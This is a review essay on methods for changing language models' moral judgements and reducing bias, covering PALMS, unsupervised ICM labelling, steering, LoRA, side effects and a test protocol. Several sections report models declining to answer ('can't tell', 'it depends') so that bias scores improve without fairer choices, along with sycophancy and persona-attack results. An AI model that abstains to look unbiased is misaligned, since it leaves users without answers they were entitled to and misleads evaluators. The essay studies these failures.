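Solaiman and Dennison (2021), then both at OpenAI, gave an early demonstration that further training on written examples can change a model's norms, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They first wrote positions on eight sensitive topics. On human characteristics, for instance, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten questions targeted topics on which the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?". The other 70 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy.

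The team fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, training each on the answers twice. With four examples per step, the largest model needed only 40 steps. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages with no particular stance, taken from books and Wikipedia.

Three raters, who didn't know which model had written a text, scored how well it matched the positions. The trained models did significantly better on every topic, and the largest model improved most. Their text was also less toxic according to Perspective API. The control models fell in between on toxicity, so training on well-written text explains part of that improvement but not all. The largest model lost little general ability. Of its 18 test scores, 12 stayed within 1% of the original model's and the rest within 3%.

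Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set, so the model had not just memorised answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect it drew on pretraining text that already expressed such positions. If so, the 80 answers selected a norm the model had learned earlier. That would explain why so few were enough, but it would also limit the method, which they acknowledge may work less well for cultures that are rare in the pretraining text.

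The training also replaced some biases with others. When the researchers had the largest original model describe Muslims, its most characteristic word was "Brotherhood"; after training, it was "Heterosexual". For Jewish people, the original models produced insults and the trained ones produced "Intelligence", which is kinder but still a stereotype. Some of the smaller trained models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

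All 40 test questions came from the eight chosen topics and had the same format as the training data, and raters judged how well the answers agreed with the developers' own positions. The results therefore show that a developer can install a chosen stance, but not how the model would respond when two norms conflict. Solaiman and Dennison describe the method as relatively cheap, but *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says it takes a lot of labour, time and money, and adds that the values of the writers and evaluators affect the result.

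### Moral labels without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to avoid using any human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used pretrained models to label moral statements as true or false, then trained the models on those labels. The labelling algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025).

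ICM searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. For a set $D$ of statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it computes

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled statements}\big) - I(D).$$

Here $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability matters in comparison. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm proceeds step by step:

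1. It gives a few statements, typically eight, random labels and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another statement, or returns to an earlier one, and shows it to the model along with the other labelled statements. The statement gets the label that the model considers most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
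4. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $d$, it still accepts with probability $e^{d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time. Early on, this helps the search to escape from poor starting labels.

Labels are also easy to predict when they are all the same, so the score includes a term for contradictions. Without that term, ICM almost always gave identical labels when Wen and colleagues had it judge which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. The method also depends on what the model has already learned. When the team invented a private preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

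Alizadeh and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test used 2,024 judgements from the Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance, and the 70B version reached about 75%. Training the base models on their own ICM labels improved the results slightly further.

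On the ETHICS benchmark, the gains varied by moral theory. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on common sense and from about 58% to 80% on deontology and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarianism. On most parts of the benchmark, models trained on ICM labels matched models trained on human labels.

In that last comparison, the models trained on human labels started as chat models, while those trained on ICM labels started as base models, so the labels were not the only difference. The two benchmarks also overlap, because the Norm Bank includes the common-sense part of ETHICS. Although ICM doesn't use human labels, the researchers scored it by its agreement with human labels. ETHICS excludes items on which its raters disagreed, so it mostly tests norms that are widely shared, at least among English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

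### Did ICM halve social bias?

Alizadeh and colleagues also measured whether models grant the same rights to everyone. The test combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as women or poor people. Base models made errors in 11.97% of cases and chat models in 9.85%, compared with 4.1% for ICM.

The 4.1% applies to the labels that ICM assigned to the test statements. The team chose not to fine-tune models for this test because that would have required setting aside some of the statements. So nobody has shown that a model trained on ICM labels makes half as many such errors in use.

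The test also rewards a known weakness of ICM, which tends to give every statement the same label unless contradictions prevent it. Affirming a right counts as correct, so marking every statement as true would give a perfect score. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this tendency. Adding false statements to the test, such as one that denies a group its rights, would show whether it does.

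Some of the errors may not be biases. Half of the statements describe the current world ("poor people have the right to own property") and half describe an ideal one ("should have the right"). All the models made fewer errors with the ideal wording. An answer that denies a statement about the current world may correctly reflect that some governments don't respect the right.

### Can coherent labels entrench a bias?

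A consistent bias makes labels easy to predict, which gives ICM no basis for removing it. For example, a model might slightly favour condemning meat when it labels four statements: "eating steak is wrong", "eating steak is fine", and the same two about bacon. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the labels imply | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of the logarithms |
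|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 0.9 | -0.42 |
| Both are fine | 0.8 | -0.89 |
| Steak is wrong, bacon is fine | 0.4 | -3.67 |

None of the three rows contains a contradiction, so ICM selects the one with the highest sum. That row's labels no longer distinguish arbitrarily between steak and bacon, which is an improvement, but they mark both as wrong. The model's slight bias therefore becomes a uniform label in the training data.

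Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, provide a theory of why such methods work. They show that a closely related procedure penalises a complete set of labels $\pi$ according to

$$-\log_2 P(\pi),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. This improves accuracy when the pretrained model is a good approximation of whatever generates the right answers. For arithmetic, that is plausible. For the question of eating meat, the procedure will favour whichever answer best fits the model's existing tendencies, and the theory offers no assurance that this is the right one.

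Qiu and colleagues compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they agree. A person with consistent prejudices can reach equilibrium without giving them up, and this familiar worry about the method applies here too.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that adding a sycophancy cue to mathematics problems made most of the unsupervised methods tested more than 10 percentage points less accurate. Most methods labelled examples by the model's most salient feature, regardless of the task in the prompt. A developer who wants labels about fairness might therefore get coherent labels about rudeness instead.

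Checking one model's labels against another's may not help. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that small changes to a sentence, such as a different pronoun, shifted judgements of fairness in ways shared by all the model families tested. ICM might reduce this kind of bias if a developer counted it as a contradiction when two sentences that differ only in a pronoun get different labels. This works because the developer already knows that the pronoun shouldn't matter, but no such rule can determine whether eating meat is wrong.

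### Training models to explain what is wrong

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, argue that models trained on verdicts alone learn superficial cues. Such a model may reject an openly violent sentence about immigrants but accept one that suggests donating a boat so that immigrants can go home. The team therefore trained three small base models to write a diagnosis of a reply before correcting it.

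They used two kinds of diagnosis. The short kind checks for explicit problems, such as insults, threats or references to identity. The long kind identifies the actions in the reply, their consequences, the moral foundations involved and whether the reply violates them. The training data for the long kind came from 23,600 human-annotated exchanges, and the data for the short kind came from 2,000 examples of toxic text. Another language model wrote the explanations. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

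| | Prompt only | Trained without explanations | Short diagnosis | Long diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of corrected replies | 0.187 | 0.491 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Unbiased answers about gender (BBQ) | 59.5% | 74.6% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Harmful replies made harmless | 50.5% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 88.3% |

On the last test, a model trained on both kinds of diagnosis together did best, at 90.5%.

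Chen and colleagues write that the long diagnosis gave the best results on social stereotypes, but in their reported scores the short one did better for every model and every kind of bias. For Qwen3 4B, the long diagnosis did worse than prompting the untrained model (86.2% against 94.4% on gender). This undermines the argument that subtle biases need the longer reasoning. The short version may do well because it teaches models to remove references to identity, and the test accepts "cannot answer" as unbiased, a weakness that also affected the experiments on self-correction by prompt.

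When the team passed the written diagnoses to three ready-made models, the models gave unbiased answers 89% to 94% of the time with the long diagnosis and 59% to 76% with the short one. So the longer explanations contain information that another model can use. It is less clear that the moral foundations contribute much, because replacing the foundations that the model had named with the annotators' own raised the accuracy of its verdicts only from 65.6% to 67.6%.

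### Changing the representation instead of the answers

Chen and colleagues train models on text and let the training procedure rearrange the activations. In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) argue that training on answers does not repair the important part. They compared the activations of 23 models with about 251,000 moral judgements from Social Chemistry 101, a crowdsourced collection of everyday norms. They used prototype theory, according to which people organise a concept around typical cases. Murder, for example, is a more typical case of harm than a careless remark.

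The models mostly failed to separate opposed moral categories or to represent how typical a case was within its category. Size, architecture and alignment training made no real difference. The researchers call this "moral indifference". The term describes how the models' activations are arranged, not an attitude.

This result may be compatible with *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, though it seems to contradict that paper's finding that concept vectors distinguish the moral foundations. Activations can lie close together overall and still differ reliably along one direction, as with the pretrained models and the Knobe effect.

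Li and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to isolate moral features in Qwen3 8B, then rearranged the relations between those features to match human judgements. The changed model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial questions, where 50% would mean no improvement. However, a win rate doesn't show how good either answer was, and they changed only one model.

A follow-up in September 2026 makes a more useful comparison. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, used the same 251,334 annotations in two ways. Standard training on answers taught the models the intended judgements, but hardly changed how their activations grouped moral concepts, and it made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The other method trained the activations directly, without showing the model any correct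 responses. One can express the general idea as minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} \big(\operatorname{sim}(h_i, h_j) - \operatorname{sim}(c_i, c_j)\big)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for case $i$, $c_i$ describes how people categorise it, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures similarity. This improved the models' stated judgements less but made them consistently harder to manipulate.

Training on behaviour doesn't always increase vulnerability. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), reinforcement learning on moral behaviour made a 27-billion-parameter model more robust to prompts that gave it an unethical persona. The average loss in its ethical score under attack fell from 0.162 to 0.031. But the training also changed the model's verdicts on ETHICS without any attack, lowering its accuracy from 78.0% to 66.5%, a drop that robustness tests alone would not have revealed.

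### Whose norms does the training install?

Social Chemistry 101 is also one of the sources of the Norm Bank, so several of these corrections draw on the same crowdworkers. The dispute over whether their judgements should guide a model began with Delphi, which researchers trained on the Norm Bank in 2021 to give moral verdicts on actions that users typed in. Delphi's answers reflect the crowdworkers' views, and its developers present the Norm Bank as a record of what those workers thought, not as a standard for others. Delphi still showed social bias after this training, even though the Norm Bank includes material meant to reduce it.

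Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that a model like Delphi can't avoid setting norms. Unlike a survey reporting that 80% of respondents consider an action rude, a model that tells the user "it's rude" makes a moral claim of its own, whatever its developers call the data. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Delphi's developers, defends the project by arguing that AI systems with millions of users already make decisions with moral implications, so declining to teach them morality doesn't keep them neutral. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't justify treating any particular crowd's average judgment as the answer.

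One response is to keep annotators' disagreement in the data. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) models each annotator separately. Some annotators tended to see virtue in a text, while others rarely applied any moral label. Two annotators with similar tendencies on care could have opposite tendencies on fairness. A single majority label erases these differences. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with the spread of human opinion on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models matched people only where people largely agreed.

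Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, question whether moral biases should be corrected at all. If a model like Delphi classifies "helping a friend spread fake news" as acceptable, they suggest treating the answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society. That is a reason to keep an uncorrected copy for research, but only a weak reason to let the model give that advice.

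The PALMS developers based their positions largely on American law and human rights principles, and did not present them as universal. They wrote that no single entity should have the power to decide how models should behave everywhere. In *improving language model behavior*, OpenAI leaves the exact choice of values to its customers, within limits it sets. This spreads the decision more widely, but mostly among businesses that build products, and the people who later ask those products for advice have no say in it.

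### Do users adopt a model's norms?

The choice of norms matters more if users come to share them. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether users do, with two chatbots based on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

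Rejecting a harmful act can come from either outlook, so the team used two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, the harm produces the best overall result, and in the other it doesn't. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of harmful acts that a person rejects in each kind, the standard calculation is

$$U = R_2 - R_1, \qquad D = \frac{R_1}{1 - U},$$

where $U$ measures concern for consequences and $D$ adherence to rules. Someone who rejects 50% of the beneficial harms and 90% of the others gets $U = 0.4$ and $D = 0.5 / 0.6 \approx 0.83$.

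Each chatbot moved people towards its own outlook. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in adherence to rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. People judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans were also asked about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with ten of the policies, and willingness to vote for all 11, through its effect on people's adherence to rules. The other chatbot had no such effect. These results come from a statistical model that estimates only the influence that passes through a person's moral outlook, so they don't establish that total support for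 each policy fell.

The policies were all new, so rejecting them meant leaving things as they were. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result partly to omission bias, a preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found to be stronger in chatbots than in people. Chatbots might therefore pass some of this bias on to their users. In the first experiment, people averaged about 49 exchanges with a chatbot that always argued from the same theory, so everyday advice would presumably affect each person less.

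## What else changes when a bias is reduced?

Even if steering or retraining halves a model's omission bias, the correction can still fail in four ways. The model may lose other abilities, as Mistral lost most of its gain in truthfulness under layer patching. Other biases may grow. The score may improve for the wrong reason, for example because the model now declines to judge hard cases. Or the improvement may disappear on dilemmas the developer didn't use.

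Researchers have measured all four problems, but mostly after reducing social stereotypes or a model's tendency to follow suggestions. Few have looked for them after correcting a moral judgement.

### Reducing one stereotype at a time

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, took ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried to reduce their stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one kind at a time. They used four methods:

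- a prompt that asks the model to avoid the stereotype
- projection removal in the second-to-last layer
- projection removal in the last five layers
- BiasEdit, which trains a small network to edit the weights of one layer until stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences are about equally probable

After each of the 160 attempts, they measured all four kinds of stereotype with StereoSet, a benchmark of short texts with three possible continuations. One text introduces a Hispanic neighbour. The continuations are that he speaks no English, that he is a teacher with a college education, and an unrelated remark about dogs. Let $L$ be the percentage of texts for which the model gives at least one related continuation a higher probability than the unrelated one, and $S$ the percentage for which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The benchmark combines them into

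$$\text{score} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50},$$

which is 100 for a coherent model with no preference. The score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of attempts. The scores for the other stereotypes got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements.

A score can worsen without the model becoming more biased. If $L$ falls from 90 to 80 while $S$ stays at 60, the score drops from 72 to 64, although the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average, and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so the 31.5% reflects this loss as well as increased stereotyping. The figures for religion are also noisy because they come from only 78 texts.

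The methods were weak. BiasEdit lowered $S$ for its target in 72.5% of attempts, the prompt in 45%, and projection removal in 42.5% (five layers) or 35% (one layer). A random disturbance would lower $S$ about half the time, so three of the four methods did no better than chance at reducing the bias they targeted. BiasEdit was helped by training on StereoSet examples, and the prompt was probably hindered because seven of the models were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. The study is good evidence that crude edits disturb small models in unintended places, but weaker evidence about the side effects of a correction that works.

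### Fewer answers instead of fairer ones

The stereotype benchmark BBQ mixes unclear questions, where the right answer is that one can't tell, with clear ones, where the text contains the answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the bias score for unclear questions is a product:

$$s = a\,(2q - 1).$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions for which the model names a person or group, and $q$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that always answers "can't tell" gets a perfect score of zero. The score for clear questions excludes "can't tell" answers, so it depends only on $q$.

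The team steered Qwen2.5 7B away from stereotypes with a contrast direction, the average difference between its activations for stereotyped and other answers. The bias score fell in all 11 BBQ categories for unclear questions, but in only 8 for clear ones. In the religion category, the score for unclear questions barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072, although the model named a group for 48.5% of them instead of 84.5%. By the formula, the answers that did name a group therefore leaned further toward the stereotype, with $2q - 1$ rising from 0.09 to 0.15.

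Steering also suppressed answers that the model should have given. In a sample of 1,500 clear questions, it switched 20.8% of answers to "can't tell", close to the 23.1% it switched among unclear questions. The rate depends heavily on the sample. For age, steering switched 0.4% of answers in a sample of 250 clear questions, but in the full set the share of "can't tell" answers rose from zero to 9.4%.

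This problem is common enough to test for, but it isn't universal. Across 99 combinations of settings, answering less often accounted for a median of 4% of the change in stereotyped answers, though it accounted for more than half in 17% of the combinations. In Llama 3.2 3B, the answer rate hardly changed and the score for clear questions fell in all six categories tested, which Li and colleagues describe as a genuine change of preference. The change was also an overcorrection, because the score ended up further from zero than it started in five of the six categories. In one, it went from 0.083 to -0.381, a much stronger lean against the stereotype than the original lean towards it.

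Their remedy, Gradient-Constrained Direction Design (GCD), builds the direction from the answer options. For each option the researchers compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that option's score fastest. If $g_A$, $g_S$ and $g_U$ are the average gradients for the counter-stereotyped, stereotyped and "can't tell" options, and $\hat g_U$ is $g_U$ scaled to length 1, then

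$$p = g_A - g_S, \qquad w = p - (p \cdot \hat g_U)\,\hat g_U.$$

The subtraction removes the part of $p$ that would change the score of "can't tell". The team scaled $w$ to length 1 and compared it with the contrast direction on new question templates. They applied the same edit to both, $h' = h - 8\,(h \cdot v)\,v$, where $v$ is the direction being tested. This edit is much stronger than ordinary projection removal, since it turns a component of 1 into -7.

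| Qwen2.5 7B | No steering | Contrast direction | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "can't tell" answers | – | +7.1 points | -0.5 points |
| Correct answers to clear questions | 48.3% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| MMLU | 54.5% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 11.6 | 101.3 | 12.8 |

GCD avoids most of the damage, but the paper's figure of a 14-fold smaller effect on the answer rate is too high, because increases in some categories cancel decreases in others. The average absolute change is 1.5 points for GCD and 7.6 for the contrast direction, a fivefold difference. GCD's correction is also small, changing the model's preference by 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the contrast direction. In the team's own check, GCD worked about as well without the subtraction, so the benefit seems to come from using gradients rather than from the subtraction. In Llama, which didn't have the problem,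 GCD made the preference slightly worse.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect as steering. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models on more than a million prompts and found that instruction tuning mainly makes models abstain.

A model can treat groups equally in its answers and still represent them differently internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications that differed only in whether the names were associated with Black or White people, and the approval rates were equal. But moving the activations for White-associated names towards those for Black-associated names changed the decisions, while the reverse edit had little effect. This doesn't prove that the models discriminate in normal use, but a later prompt or round of tuning might bring the difference back into their answers.

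### Errors recovered and correct answers lost

A test of suggestibility has an advantage over BBQ because researchers can ask the same question with and without a misleading cue. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* did this for seven kinds of cue, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact, or a fake earlier answer by the model. Using questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, the researchers averaged its activations where the cue changed the answer, subtracted the average where it didn't, and steered against the resulting direction. For each model, they chose the steering strength that corrected the most errors while preserving at least 90% of the answers that the cue hadn't changed.

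The last column of the table follows from the other two. If a cue changes a share $f$ of the answers, and steering repairs a share $r$ of those but spoils a share $l$ of the rest, it helps overall only when

$$f r > (1 - f)\, l, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad f > \frac{l}{r + l}.$$

| Model | Errors repaired ($r$) | Correct answers spoiled ($l$) | Cue must change at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 2.3% | 14% of answers |
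| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 5.2% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.7% | 7.2% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 3.6% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2% | 9.6% | 42% |

For Mistral, steering has a net benefit only when the cue misleads the model more than 40% of the time. Steering can only do harm on questions with no cue, where accuracy fell to between 94% and 98%. A random direction corrected under 5% of the errors, so the corrections depend on the specific directions learned.

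The direction for one bias also repaired errors from other biases. At the strength that repaired the most errors, a bias's own direction repaired 29.2% of errors in Llama and another bias's direction repaired 21.9%. In Qwen, they repaired 18.5% and 13.3%. The directions in Llama had an average cosine similarity of about 0.07, so a developer can't infer from a small overlap that an edit won't affect other biases.

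The team always tested the directions on a dataset it had not used to build them, and they held up. Changing the answer format is a harder test. The models gave all these answers as single letters, and when the researchers let models reason in writing in a pilot, the direction they found was much weaker and almost entirely different.

### Steering compared with low-rank fine-tuning

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares steering with LoRA on the same bias and data. The researchers gave six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters the beginning of a tweet in African American English and had them choose between a continuation in the same dialect and one in Standard American English. To steer the models, they built a dialect direction from 7,000 tweets paired with translations and added it at four layers. They also trained a LoRA update on matching continuations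 from the same pairs. The table gives the share of tweets for which the model chose the matching dialect.

| Model | Unchanged | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

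Steering gained 18 to 24 points and LoRA 6 to 12. With steering, the models still matched Standard English about as often as before, and their scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, changed by at most 2.5 points. Perplexity on Standard English rose by less than 5% in five models but by 19% in Phi-3. Three native speakers from the research team compared continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the original in 9.8%.

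The percentages themselves mean little, because cutting the tweets at a different point raised Phi-4's unsteered rate from 40% to 60%, as much as steering did. The methods can still be compared with each other, because they were all tested on the same cuts. Steering reduced the bias but didn't remove it, since the steered models still chose Standard English for a third to a half of the tweets.

A broader comparison favours prompting and LoRA over activation steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with hundreds of concepts that a text might express. No form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects overall. In the smaller model, LoRA raised the expression of a concept by 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 2, while a steering vector computed as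 a simple difference of averages raised it by 0.31. Both made the answers less relevant to the question by a similar amount (0.30 and 0.27). In four other languages, the vector worked as well as it had in English, but the loss of relevance grew to 0.61.

The data may explain why the two studies disagree. The dialect researchers had thousands of pairs with the same meaning, so each pair differed in little except dialect, and they chose the layers by testing which ones affected the preference. Yang and colleagues had 72 pairs per concept and applied most steering methods at one fixed layer. Someone correcting a moral judgement will usually be closer to Yang and colleagues' situation, with a few hundred stories that differ in more than their morality, so they should at least try a prompt and LoRA before settling on steering.

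### Do these results apply to moral judgement?

The confusion between answering less and answering better very probably applies to moral biases too. Steering hardly changed how often models chose StereoSet's unrelated sentence, and Li and colleagues conclude that the problem arises only when a test offers a legitimate way of not answering. Moral questions nearly always offer one, since "it depends" fits any dilemma. Cheung and colleagues found an omission bias of about 49 points in the models' answers to questions about helping. If an edit made a model decline 60% of these questions, whether or not helping required a change, and a researcher counted refusals as not helping, the bias would appear to shrink to about 20 points even though the model's remaining choices were the same. BBQ's clear questions reveal this kind of failure, but a set of hard dilemmas has no such questions unless somebody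 adds easy cases.

Side effects on other norms also seem likely, because the directions for different moral concerns overlap and models appear to use a common signal of approval. For example, the loyalty vector that Andersen and Dichas used on Gemma raised the model's authority score more than its loyalty score. The rates in the StereoSet study don't reliably indicate how often this would happen, because they depend on that benchmark and on four particular methods.

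The results on suggestibility apply most directly to users who hint at the verdict they want. But measuring "errors repaired" requires a right answer, and a contested dilemma has no agreed one. A researcher could instead compare the model's verdict with the one it gives without the hint, though this would test only whether the model is consistent. The dialect result is the hardest to apply to moral bias. Two sentences can express the same thought in different dialects, which isolates the effect of dialect, but two opposing verdicts on the same case necessarily differ in content.

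### A test protocol for a moral correction

Suppose again that the target is omission bias. The following tests, run before and after the correction, would catch the failures described above.

1. **Held-out dilemmas.** Divide the scenarios before building the correction, and keep all versions of a story on the same side. Choose the layer, strength or training time on one side and report results only from the other. With 100 new scenarios and a rate near 30%, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a small improvement needs several hundred.

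2. **Reworded questions.** Repeat Huang's reversals of the question, the options and the labels, reverse the default as well, and include free-text answers. Add irrelevant text to some of the stories too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that such text changed verdicts while the moral concerns in the models' explanations stayed nearly the same, so reading the explanations is not enough.

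3. **Refusals counted separately.** Report how often the model declines or says that it depends, then compute the bias on the dilemmas that it answered both before and after. The choice of cases matters: when Li and colleagues reweighted one set of results to match the questions answered originally, more than half of an apparent increase in bias disappeared.

4. **Untargeted norms.** Include deliberate cruelty, accidents, broken promises and unfair treatment, along with a test of stereotypes. Some of these cases should be easy, so that a model which now excuses everything, or refuses everything, fails visibly.

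5. **Factual and reasoning benchmarks.** MMLU and GSM8K are reasonable choices, but multiple-choice scores can stay steady while written answers drift off the question. Somebody should also rate fluency and relevance, in every language that the model's users speak.

6. **A human reference with its spread.** Publish the share of people who chose each option, and say who they were. If 55% approve of an action, a model that never approves is 55 points away from them and one that always approves is 45 points away, so reversing every verdict brings it only 10 points closer. For questionnaires, compare changes with the differences between people. Norwegians' loyalty scores had a standard deviation of 4.6, which makes a one-point shift small. The average alone can also mislead: Andersen and Dichas found that Qwen2.5 1.5B came close to the Norwegian averages by giving most items the same rating.

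7. **Simple alternatives.** Run the same tests with a plain instruction in the prompt and, for steering, with a random direction. A correction that does no better than the prompt is probably not worth its side effects.

The developer should set limits on acceptable losses before seeing any results, because with this many measurements a few will look good by luck. The right limits depend on how the model will be used. Keeping 90% of correct answers was a sensible rule for an experiment on suggestibility, but a model that advises patients on whether to have an operation should not lose a tenth of its sound judgements.
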